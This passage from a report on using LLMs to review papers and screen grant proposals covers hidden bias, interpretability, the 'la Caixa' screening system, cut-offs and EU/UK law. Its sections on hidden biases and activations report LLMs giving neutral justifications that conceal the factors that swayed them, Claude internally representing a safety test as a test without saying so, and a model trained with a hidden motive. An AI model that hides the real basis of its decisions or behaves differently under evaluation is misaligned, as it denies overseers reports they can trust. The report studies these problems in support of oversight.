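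Later experiments used more realistic decisions, but mostly about people rather than papers. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had LLMs decide which job applicants to interview. In one test, they added one line to anonymised CVs saying that the applicant belonged to a university's alumni network. The university had either mostly Black students, such as Howard, or mostly White students and similar standing, such as Georgetown. This line biased the decisions, but the LLMs' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications that did not reveal the bias.

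*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such hidden factors. An LLM reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions. The system then writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor as hidden if it changes decisions significantly and the written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

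All seven models had at least one hidden factor, with effects ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 92 more approvals among 2,500 applications. In one pair printed in the paper, the finances are identical, but the model's reasoning describes the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. The model mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

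Every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, unlike the prestige bias found in paper scoring. More importantly for reviews, reasons that seem sound can still leave out a factor that changed the decision. Some of these hidden factors could also matter directly for papers. For example, two models' loan approval rates rose by 3.3 and 4.4 points when the application had a more formal tone.

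These results are fairly solid. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted secret biases in a model, the system found 85% of them. However, the rewritten applications sometimes differed in more than the intended factor. An LLM also judged whether the model's reasoning cited that factor, and it agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Finally, a factor the model doesn't mention can still be a legitimate one.

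Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the factors being tested much more often than the other models did. One factor related to race came up in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. These mentions explain only part of why Grok had fewer hidden biases, since most of the factors that affected other models had no significant effect on it. A mention also doesn't prove that a factor influenced the decision. In the loan task, Grok's responses often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

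Nobody seems to have run this full test on paper reviews. The closest evidence is from Jinadu and colleagues, who tested paper recommendations. Telling models to ignore prestige removed most mentions of it from their justifications but reduced its effect on the recommendations much less. Some LLM reviewers give the affiliation as a reason. Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote a Gemini review that listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints", and another review that called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon. Other reviews gave authors from little-known universities the benefit of the doubt, for example by guessing that the paper was their first submission. DeepSeek-R1 generally mentioned affiliations without judging them.

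The researchers read these reviews for examples and did not count how often each kind occurred. Still, a review like the one about Lagos is useful to an editor, who can discard it and remove affiliations from the model's input. A review that doesn't mention the affiliation is no evidence that the affiliation had no effect.

Authors can't rely on an LLM's account of what would have changed its rating. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2025), who found that LLMs can't reliably identify the smallest change that would alter their answer. The changes LLMs suggest are either far larger than necessary or too small. To find out what would change the rating, authors have to make the change and score the paper again several times.

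### Reading a model's internal activity

An LLM calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a paper and rating it. These contain much more information than the text the model writes, so researchers have tried to explain its output directly from them.

Karvonen and Marks used activations both to test for a bias and to reduce it. They ran a model on texts about people of different races, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference between the averages, which gave them a direction that tracks race. While the model was judging CVs, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction, so that the activations no longer indicated either group. They did the same for gender. In every test, the gap in interview rates fell from as much as 12 percentage points to below 2.5. It also shrank in the test with university alumni networks, which is good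 evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to the university's prestige.

A funder could test whether a model uses prestige by comparing its activations on texts that differ only in the institution, finding the direction that represents prestige, and neutralising it. If the scores changed, the model had been using prestige, even if it had inferred it from a blinded paper. The funder would need a model whose activations it can edit, which rules out most commercial ones. The direction might also capture something legitimate that goes along with prestige, such as the scale of the project.

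Newer tools translate activations into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two modified copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close match, on the assumption that a text must contain much of the activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

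*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains a model's activations in text. In one safety test, these texts showed signs 16% of the time that Claude's activations represented the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote this in its reasoning. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. The tool also picks up traits of a user that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation, so it might show that an LLM reviewer had worked out who wrote a blinded paper.

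That would not show that the author's identity changed the rating, since a model can represent a fact without using it. Anthropic reports that the texts also sometimes contain details that are not in the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not directly reward faithful texts. The tool takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. Anthropic has released versions for several open models, so a funder that runs one of those models on its own computers could try it, but nobody seems to have published a test on paper scores.

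The developers now aim for less than a full explanation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from focusing on fully understanding how neural networks work to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

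Written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. A funder that moves to a stronger model may get better reviews but have less insight into where the ratings come from.

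### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded from problems like these that people should stop trying to explain unreadable models after the fact. She argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

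An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend only on age and criminal record, in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed. If so, the simple model showed a reliance on race that COMPAS didn't have, as in the journal example.

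She therefore proposes that nobody use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require anyone offering an unreadable model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. Funding decisions are arguably high-stakes for the applicant, although less so than prison sentences.

Rudin argues that interpretable models are often little or no less accurate than other models when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised facts, such as age or past convictions. This is probably true of some paper scores too. In some REF subjects, the trained models hardly beat a simple baseline, so using an interpretable model instead would have lost little accuracy.

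But papers consist mostly of text, and the facts about them that fit easily into a simple formula are mostly the journal, the institution and the author's record. LLM4Impact, for example, lost more accuracy without the text than without the graph of references, authors, journals and institutions. A funder that insisted on a readable formula could end up with a model that relied more on prestige than the one it replaced, though everyone could see that it did.

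As a compromise, an LLM can answer narrow questions about the text, such as whether a proposal justifies its sample size, and a simple formula like the one above can combine the answers. A person can check each answer against the proposal in a minute or two. This works well for questions with a clear answer but badly for novelty or significance, where the LLM's answer would be as hard to explain as an overall score. The funder would also have to run swap tests on the answers, because any bias in them would affect the combined score.

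Another objection is that human panels are opaque too. In the experiment with Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, reviewers rejected the same paper far more often when they saw the name of Inoua, who was unknown, than when they saw that of Smith, a Nobel laureate. They presumably gave scientific reasons, and few probably knew how much the name had influenced them. If we accept written reasons from people, it seems unfair to require more from a model.

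Human judgement is also opaque, which is a good reason not to require a complete explanation of every machine score. It is a weaker reason to accept a model's written explanations without checking them, because different reviewers make partly different mistakes, while a model can repeat the same one across thousands of papers. A funder can also test a model in ways it can't test a panel, such as by scoring the same paper 50 times under different names or with each section removed in turn. These checks take little effort, so the opacity of human judgement doesn't justify skipping them.

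### Combining explanations with swap tests

A swap test can detect only the effects of changes the tester thought to make. An explanation can reveal a factor that nobody suspected, such as the ethics section that lowered a proposal's score, or the affiliation that a review listed as a concern. It can also show which part of a particular paper affected its score, whereas a swap test on 200 papers gives an average that may not apply to the paper an editor is considering.

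A swap test shows whether changing an input changes the score. Its result doesn't depend on how a method fills in missing inputs or on whether the model's stated reasons are accurate. In the example with correlated inputs, lowering the author's record to 0 leaves the journal-only model's score at 2 and lowers the mixed model's to 1. Both results are correct, whereas the Shapley credits depended on the version used. The swap test would still miss an advantage that reaches the score through the journal, unless the tester also changed the journal.

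It therefore makes sense to use explanations to find possible causes of a low score and swap tests to check them. If the ethics section lowers a proposal's score, the funder could have an editor improve the section's English without changing its content, then score both versions. In a separate test, it could replace the small local hospital named there with a famous one, changing nothing else. If only the better English raises the score, the model is probably marking down the writing. If only the famous hospital does, the funder has found prestige bias in a section it might never have checked.

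## Setting the cut-off, checking rejections and retraining

A funder that understands its model's scores must still decide what score is low enough to reject a proposal, who should check the rejections, and what the model should learn from them when it is retrained. The "la Caixa" Foundation has used a model to screen real proposals since 2023, and its published figures show how some of these choices turn out.

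### How the "la Caixa" system works

The foundation's biomedical programme pays up to €500,000 for a project at one organisation and up to €1 million for a consortium. At least three outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8. The highest-scoring proposals in each field go to interviews, where a panel chooses the winners. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025), a summary of a *Nature* news report, these experts complained that they often had to assess immature proposals. The foundation also had trouble finding good reviewers, who tend to refuse a heavy workload, so it wanted to remove the weakest proposals before the experts saw them.

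According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the three language models that then screen the proposals are BioELECTRA and two versions of BioLinkBERT. Each model independently puts a new proposal into one of three classes, which in 2023 stood for marks below 5.54, from 5.54 to 6.19, and above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two members of earlier selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it gets a full review like the rest.

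The foundation requires all three models to agree, to avoid unfair rejections. If each model wrongly flagged 10% of the good proposals, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would flag only 0.1% of them. But these models learned from the same proposals and marks, and two of them are closely related, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging good proposals that are unusual.

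The reviewers' marks are also only a rough guide to who wins. In 2020, the average finalist moved 3.79 places out of 12 between the reviewers' ranking and the panel's. Shuffling 12 proposals at random would move them 3.97 places on average, so the marks barely predicted the panel's ranking of the finalists. This matters less for screening, where the models only have to tell the weakest proposals from the rest, but it is still a good reason to set the cut-off well below the level at which proposals compete for interviews.

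### The 2022 trial

In 2022 the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process, so all 546 eligible proposals still got a full review. All three models flagged 116 proposals, at least two flagged 160, and at least one flagged 216. The experts looked at all 216, plus 13 that no model had flagged. They rescued 30 proposals, which left 86 that a live system would have removed.

One of the 86 proposals won a grant, although two experts had confirmed its removal. The project was very different from those that usually succeed, and the outside reviewers had disagreed about it because some thought its impact would be too local. The experts also voted to discard one of the 13 unflagged proposals. It too was unusual for the programme and won a grant.

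Few proposals win a grant in any case, which weakens the claim by Newman-Griffis and colleagues that one error in 86 is a high level of accuracy. The programme funds 25 to 33 projects a year, so 86 proposals picked at random would have included only four or five winners, and at most one winner about 2% to 7% of the time. Interviews provide better evidence because about 80 proposals reach that stage each year. A random 86 would have included about 13 of them, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention only the one that won.

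The procedure was therefore much better than chance at finding weak proposals, but one trial is too small to show how often it would reject a winner. One error in 86 is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 6.3%. As a share of winners the loss is larger, since one project is 3% to 4% of the grants awarded in a year.

### Results since 2023

The system went live the next year. The table combines results from the trial with figures from "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2023) and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the same page. The numbers flagged and rescued in 2025 come from Briefly.

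| Call | Submitted | Flagged | Rescued | Removed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | not given |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 33 |
| 2024 | 580 | not given | not given | 41 | 29 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 34 |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 | 32 |

In four years of live use, the foundation removed 258 of 2,587 proposals, or 10%. If the error rate from the 2022 trial still applied, about three of the 258 would have won a grant if they had stayed in, though the confidence interval runs from none to about 16. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works at the foundation, told *Nature* that the removed proposals have "no chance of being finally selected", which the trial shows is not quite true.

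The saving in work is modest. In 2025, removing 76 proposals saved at least 228 full reviews, about 11% of the total, but two experts had to check each of the 122 flagged proposals, making 244 checks. The system saves effort only if a check takes much less time than a full review. At a workshop after the trial, many of the experts doubted that it was worth the effort for a programme of this size. The foundation replied that any reduction in reviewers' work helps, and that other programmes could use the method on a larger scale.

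Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the models flag too many proposals led by women. The foundation doesn't publish flags by gender, but it does publish failures at the eligibility stage by gender, which include the removals and a handful of other cases. In 2023, 10.2% of women's proposals and 14.7% of men's failed. In 2026, the figures were 11.1% and 8.6%. Over the four years, they were 10.3% and 10.0%, which shows no sign of an overall gap. But women's proposals failed more often in both 2025 and 2026, which is worth watching. The models could also have flagged one group too often without affecting these figures, if the experts then overturned more of that group's flags.

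A false rejection now harms the applicant more than it used to. "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers from leading a proposal in 2027 if they led one in 2026 that failed the content check, or one that got a full review and scored below 5.50. An applicant with a weak proposal therefore loses little by failing the check, but an applicant with a strong one can lose two chances at a grant.

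### How strict to be

A stricter cut-off saves more reviews but rejects more good proposals. One way to choose is to compare the two costs. Let c be the cost of a full review and L the loss from rejecting a proposal that would have won. If a proposal has a probability p of winning, reviewing it is worthwhile when

p × L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose a full review takes three reports, and the funder would commission 150 extra reports to avoid losing one winner. It should then review every proposal with more than a 3/150 = 2% chance of winning. Many classification programs default to a cut-off of 50%, which would be far too high here. Only 4% of the proposals in the 2026 "la Caixa" call won, so a model with accurate probabilities would put hardly any proposal above 50%.

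This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 2% of proposals given a 2% chance of winning do win. A funder with 30 winners a year needs many years of data to check that. It can more easily estimate how many good proposals it would lose at different cut-offs. The table shows the share of proposals in the reviewers' top tenth that a model would reject, assuming its scores and the reviewers' marks both follow bell curves. Gemma achieved a correlation of 0.26 in the UKRI trial, while 0.6 represents a much better model.

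| Share of all proposals rejected | Top proposals lost, correlation 0.26 | Top proposals lost, correlation 0.6 | Top proposals lost, random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 50% |

As a funder rejects a larger share of proposals, the number of top proposals lost grows faster than the amount of reviewing saved. With the weaker model, rejecting 50% instead of 20% saves two and a half times as much reviewing but loses three and a half times as many top proposals. CRANE's AI tool rejected half of the proposals in its call. If it was no better than Gemma, it would have rejected about a third of the best ones, though its accuracy does not seem to be public.

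Technopolis Group cites studies in which AI agreed with people about clearly strong and clearly weak proposals but struggled with the ones in between. This is another reason to reject only a small share of proposals at the bottom.

"la Caixa" might have room to be slightly stricter. Of the proposals that one or two of the models put in the bottom class in 2023, only one reached an interview, and it didn't win, so flagging these as well would not have lost a grant that year. However, the experts would have had more proposals to check. In the 2022 trial, accepting a flag from any single model would have added 100 proposals to the 116 flagged.

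### Why accuracy hides false rejections

Accuracy, the share of all proposals that a model classifies correctly, can be a very misleading measure for screening, though funders often use it to judge models. A program that rejected all 800 proposals in the 2026 "la Caixa" call would have awarded no grants but classified 768 proposals correctly, an accuracy of 96%.

Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, show the same problem with real systems. They used 959 proposals to an Indian national programme that preferred policy research to technology development. A committee had sent 323 to expert review and rejected the other 636. The researchers tested whether two automatic methods would make the same choices from each proposal's objectives alone. One looked for keywords that people had chosen to match the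 programme's priorities. The other asked an LLM whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes, and also rejected any proposal that contained certain phrases.

The table adds a program that rejects everything, for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False rejections | Unsuitable proposals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 80.92% | 78.95% | 68 | 115 |
| LLM | 71.74% | 45.82% | 175 | 96 |
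| Reject everything | 66.32% | 0% | 323 | 0 |

The LLM's accuracy is about nine percentage points lower than the keywords', but its recall is far lower, since it rejected more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to read. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but passing an unsuitable proposal wastes some reviewing time, while a false rejection usually ends the proposal's chances. Nagarajappa and colleagues therefore argue that funders should judge a first screen mainly by its recall.

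These results don't show that keywords are generally better than LLMs. The LLM passed only 244 proposals, while the keywords passed 370, so much of the gap in recall comes from how strict each method was. If the keyword method had randomly dropped 126 of the proposals it passed, to match the LLM's total, it would have kept about 168 of the committee's choices. Its recall would then have been 52%, not much above the LLM's 46%. A different prompt, without the automatic exclusions, might have closed the gap.

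The task also suited keywords, because the committee was judging whether proposals fitted the call, not how good the science was. The paper doesn't name the LLM or report whether the researchers tested the keywords on proposals that weren't used to choose them. Keywords let staff see exactly why the method rejected a proposal, but applicants who learn the list can add the right words.

Even the keyword method rejected 21% of the proposals that the committee had selected, which is far too many for automatic rejection. The programme could have rejected only the 495 proposals that both methods turned down, much as "la Caixa" requires three models to agree. This rule would have sent 464 proposals to the committee instead of 370. The published tables don't show how many false rejections it would have prevented.

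### How the human check can fail

Human checkers are supposed to catch the false rejections that remain. The experts at "la Caixa" overrule the models fairly often. They rescued 26% of the flagged proposals in the 2022 trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025.

However, the proposals the experts kept in the process did badly. None of the 30 from 2022 reached an interview. One of the 35 from 2023 did, but it didn't win. If these 65 had been average proposals, about ten would have reached an interview. The one flagged proposal that won in 2022 was among those the experts had agreed to remove.

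Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give several reasons why the check might fail. The experts know that the models have flagged a proposal, and some said that this could stop them from approaching it neutrally. They also look at the proposal only briefly. Finally, they have an incentive to agree with the models, because they may have to justify overruling an algorithm but not following it.

The foundation tries to counter this by telling the experts that a mistaken rescue only adds some reviewing time, whereas a mistaken removal could lose a valuable project. Some experts suggested hiding which proposals the models had flagged. The foundation rejected this because the experts would then have to review each proposal fully, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

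It is hard to say how much the experts defer to the models. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think deference may explain why the experts missed the flagged winner. But the experts also voted to discard a winner that no model had flagged. They know what the programme usually funds, so they may simply share the models' bias towards familiar work. If that is the main problem, hiding the flags won't help much, and the foundation should instead add a checker from outside the programme.

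Evidence from other settings doesn't establish how often people would follow an AI recommendation to reject a paper. In a survey at AAAI-26, some committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, but those reviews contained no ratings.

A funder could test for deference with a small experiment. It would mix the flagged proposals with about as many unflagged ones and ask the experts whether they have a reasonable doubt about removing each one. It would tell them about the flag for only a random half of the flagged proposals. If the experts rescued fewer of these than of the other half, the flag must have influenced them. With 122 flagged proposals, the experiment would reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more in the rescue rate, so the funder would need to repeat it over several years to find a smaller effect.

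Another option is to let people judge first. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a trial at a funder that receives over 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. Human reviewers assessed every letter as usual, and the decision-makers saw the AI's reports only shortly before they settled the shortlist. The AI had ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs more than a thousand times. This took two days and cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

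This order keeps the AI from influencing anyone's first opinion and lets the funder see which opinions change afterwards. But it doesn't reduce the reviewing at that stage, because people still read everything. For a funder with thousands of proposals and too few reviewers, that removes much of the reason for using a model.

Stanford Impact Labs also tested the AI on more than 200 past applications, and it was about as good as the human reviewers at identifying the ones that had won funding. However, a proposal could win only if those reviewers had shortlisted it, so if the AI had picked a brilliant project that they had overlooked, the test would have counted this as a mistake.

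### Retraining on rejected proposals

"la Caixa" has a similar gap in its data. It retrains its models every year, but nobody knows how the 258 proposals it has removed since 2023 would have done. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the foundation counts each confirmed removal as a "win" because the models and two experts agreed and nobody had to do any more work, which means that false rejections are counted as wins too.

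The removed proposals can also affect the next model. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that, as the system develops, the bottom class will include proposals removed at screening, which have no marks, as well as those with the lowest marks. They rely on the human experts to keep this data sound. If the experts wrongly confirm a removal, the proposal becomes an example of failure, and the next model is more likely to flag similar work.

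For example, suppose the training data contains ten proposals on an unusual topic, and reviewers put four of them in the bottom class. Ten more of the same quality arrive the next year. The models flag five of these, the experts confirm all five, and reviewers put two of the other five in the bottom class. If the flagged proposals were no worse than the rest, only eight of the 20 belong in the bottom class, or 40%. But the new training data has 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 of them in that class, or 55%. The next model will be stricter with the topic even though the proposals haven't got worse.

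Leaving the removed proposals out of the training data avoids this mistake but causes another. If the models are mostly right, the removed proposals are the weakest, and a model trained without them has fewer and fewer examples of the work it is supposed to identify, so it may start to pass such proposals. The foundation also adjusts the boundaries between the classes from year to year, and if the weakest proposals are never marked, it may put average ones in the bottom class.

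Resubmissions could have revealed some mistaken rejections, since a proposal that was rejected one year and won the next would point to a mistake. The 2027 rules make this much rarer by barring the leader of a rejected proposal from leading another in the next call. The foundation could also check whether the projects it removed later won money elsewhere. That would be cheap and worth doing, but other funders have different priorities, and many of the projects may never get another chance.

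### Full reviews for a random sample

The best remedy is to give a random share of the flagged proposals a full review. Those that the experts decide to keep already get one, so the funder only has to sample from the proposals it would otherwise remove. In 2025, "la Caixa" could have sampled a quarter of its 76 removals, which would have meant 57 extra reviews for 19 proposals. The reviewers should not know which proposals were sampled, and those proposals must be able to win a grant, or the reviewers and the panel would have no reason to take them seriously.

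These reviews also correct the training data. Each of the 19 proposals would count four times in the next training round, once for itself and three times to stand in for removed proposals that nobody reviewed. Each rescued proposal would count once. On average, the training data would contain the right mix of good and bad work, although with so few proposals the mix could be quite wrong in any single year.

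It takes many such reviews to find a rare mistake. If a share r of the removed proposals would have won, the chance of finding at least one winner among n full reviews is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If the false-rejection rate is 2%, a funder needs to fully review 149 flagged proposals for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly rejected. That is more than the 122 proposals that "la Caixa" flagged in 2025, and would take almost eight years at 19 reviews a year. At the trial's rate of 1.2%, the funder would need 257 reviews, almost exactly the number of proposals "la Caixa" has removed since 2023. If all 19 proposals failed full review one year, that would be only weak evidence of a low rate, because it would happen about 38% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

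The marks from the full reviews provide useful information sooner. If they have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 19 proposals has a standard error of about 0.23 points, which is small enough to show whether the removed proposals are clearly below the cut-off on average, for example at 5.0 instead of 5.54. But the average can look fine even if the system occasionally rejects an outstanding project, so the funder should also count the winners over the years.

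A funder that wants an answer sooner could repeat the 2022 trial every few years and give every flagged proposal a full review. In 2025 this would have added at least 228 reviews, increasing the number outside experts had to do by about 12%. Two such years would produce more than the 149 results needed. Funders with similar programmes could also combine their results if they define a false rejection the same way.

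The sample can include some kinds of proposal at a higher rate than others. Both winners that the experts voted to discard in 2022 were unusual for the programme, so a funder could review half of the unusual removals and a tenth of the rest. It would then count each sampled unusual proposal twice in the training data, and each of the others ten times, to correct for the different sampling rates.

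Technopolis Group recommends that funders monitor false rejections and audit the cases in which AI and experts disagree. Auditing only those disagreements would have missed the flagged winner in 2022, because the models and both experts agreed to remove it. It was discovered only because every proposal in that trial got a full review.

A funder should keep taking these samples even if the results look good for the first few years, because applicants may adapt. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025), in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, report that the foundation plans to give the public access to the screening algorithm. If applicants can run it on their drafts, many will probably rewrite them until the flag disappears. The models would then flag fewer proposals even though the science hadn't improved, and the proposals they still flagged might increasingly come from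 people who didn't know about the tool or had no time to use it.

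## Giving authors reasons and a way to contest the score

Fully reviewing a random sample of rejections helps a funder find its mistakes, but it doesn't help an applicant outside the sample. To show that a score was wrong, an applicant needs to know that the funder used a model, how the score affected the decision, what information the model received, and why the score was low. The applicant also needs someone with the power to reverse the decision.

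### Where a challenge usually fails

Suppose a biologist called Marta proposes a study of a parasitic disease at a small rural hospital. An LLM reviewer gives the proposal a low score, a checker confirms the rejection after a brief look, and Marta gets an email saying the proposal won't go to expert review.

An author may not know that a model was involved. CRANE told applicants only that it might use AI in the initial assessment, which left them unsure whether it had. Even where AI is banned, an author can't be sure that none was used, because a reviewer may have ignored the ban.

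If the funder confirms that it used a model, it will probably add that a person made the final decision. That can be true whether the checker read the proposal for an hour or glanced at it for a minute. It would help Marta more to know whether a low score was enough for a rejection, and how often the checkers overrule the model.

The model may also have worked from incomplete information. For example, the software may have lost the page with Marta's pilot data when it converted her file to plain text. This is one of the easiest errors to prove, because she only needs to compare the model's input with her proposal, but the funder has to show her that input.

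Reasons help an author most when she can check them. If an LLM's review wrongly lists the sample-size calculation as missing, she can point to the page where it appears. The LLM's written reasons can't establish whether that complaint lowered the score, but she has still found a factual error. If the criticism is that the project's likely impact is limited, she can only offer a different opinion.

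Even with good evidence, she needs someone other than the original checker to consider it before the funder spends the money. Some calls leave enough time for this. In its 2027 call, the "la Caixa" Foundation checks eligibility in November and December and runs the expert reviews from January to April, so it could still add a reinstated proposal to the reviews in January.

Marta could never detect a bias that shows up only across many decisions. Suppose a model passes 50 of every 100 proposals from famous universities but only 40 of every 100 equally good ones from little-known universities. Of the 60 it rejects from the second group, 50 would have failed without the bias, and none of the 60 applicants can tell whether they are among the other ten. A funder with 400 proposals in each group would see 200 passes against 160, a gap that is unlikely to be chance, and could run a swap test to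 find out whether the university's name caused it. Individual appeals therefore can't replace testing by the funder.

### Automated decisions under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

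The "la Caixa" Foundation promises in the *Rules for Participation* for its 2025 health research call that personal data "will not be subject to automated decisions" and that no proposal will fail without human experts looking at it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues likewise rely on the human check to comply with Article 22. Two credit-scoring rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that having a person in the process may not always be enough.

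In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

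If a funding panel nearly always follows a model's score, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though the panel signs it off. The "la Caixa" experts are in a better position because they overruled 38% of the flags in 2025. But the court in the SCHUFA case set no percentage, and nobody knows how it would treat a panel that overrules 10%. SCHUFA was also a separate organisation from the lender. If a funder runs its own model, the dispute would probably be about whether its human check is real.

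In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

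If this applied to research funding, a funder might have to test changed versions of Marta's proposal and tell her which changes raised the score. Telling her only that its model compares proposals with past ones would not be enough.

No court seems to have decided whether Article 22 covers research funding. One doubt is whether a proposal without names is personal data. The "la Caixa" rules describe the text given to the model as "not including personal data". However, in the Nowak case (2017), the Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's written answers, and the examiner's comments on them, are the candidate's personal data. A proposal likewise reflects its author's knowledge and reasoning, and the funder knows who wrote it even if the model isn't given the name. So removing the names probably doesn't take a proposal outside the GDPR. If so, applicants could also use the ordinary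 right of access to their data to request the score and any comments, whether or not Article 22 applies.

It is also unclear whether losing a grant affects a person significantly enough for the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to apply. The GDPR's preamble gives refused online credit and automated recruitment as examples. A grant may pay the applicant's salary, but the funder often awards it to the university. Applicants to "la Caixa" have a stronger argument, because a rejection at the screening stage now bars the project leader personally from leading a proposal in the next call.

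The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may automate decisions.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, admission to education, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits but doesn't name research funding. This matters to applicants because Article 86 grants a right to an explanation for most of the listed systems. People affected by a decision based on one of these systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

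Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that their system is not high-risk, though they use some of the requirements as a guide. Technopolis Group argues that such a system can still be "high-impact" because it may affect who gets public money. It says funders should build in oversight and a way to contest decisions from the start. Some schemes may be closer to the high-risk list than others. A fellowship that comes with a job could count as recruitment, and a doctoral scholarship as admission to education, but these readings are untested too.

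### Public bodies' duty to give reasons

Public funders have duties that private foundations and journals don't. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. This duty covers the European Research Council (ERC), which funds research on the EU's behalf. ERC rules also allow evaluation reviews and complaints. Under the regulation for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, a review can examine only whether the funder followed the procedure, not the reviewers' scientific judgment.

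That limit matters less if the complaint is about AI. The ERC forbids reviewers to delegate their assessment to an AI system, so an applicant who could show that a reviewer had done so would have a procedural complaint, although this would be hard to prove.

France requires a public body that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the body must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, what data it processed, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. This explanation is easy to give for a points formula but much harder for a language model.

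British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. In a 1993 case, the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged its rating in the national research assessment, a forerunner of the REF. The High Court held that the funding council did not have to explain a purely academic judgement. A funder might rely on that case to defend an unexplained machine score, but an applicant could reply that no academic had made the judgement. No court seems to have ruled on this.

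### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They generally allow significant decisions to be solely automated unless the decisions use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

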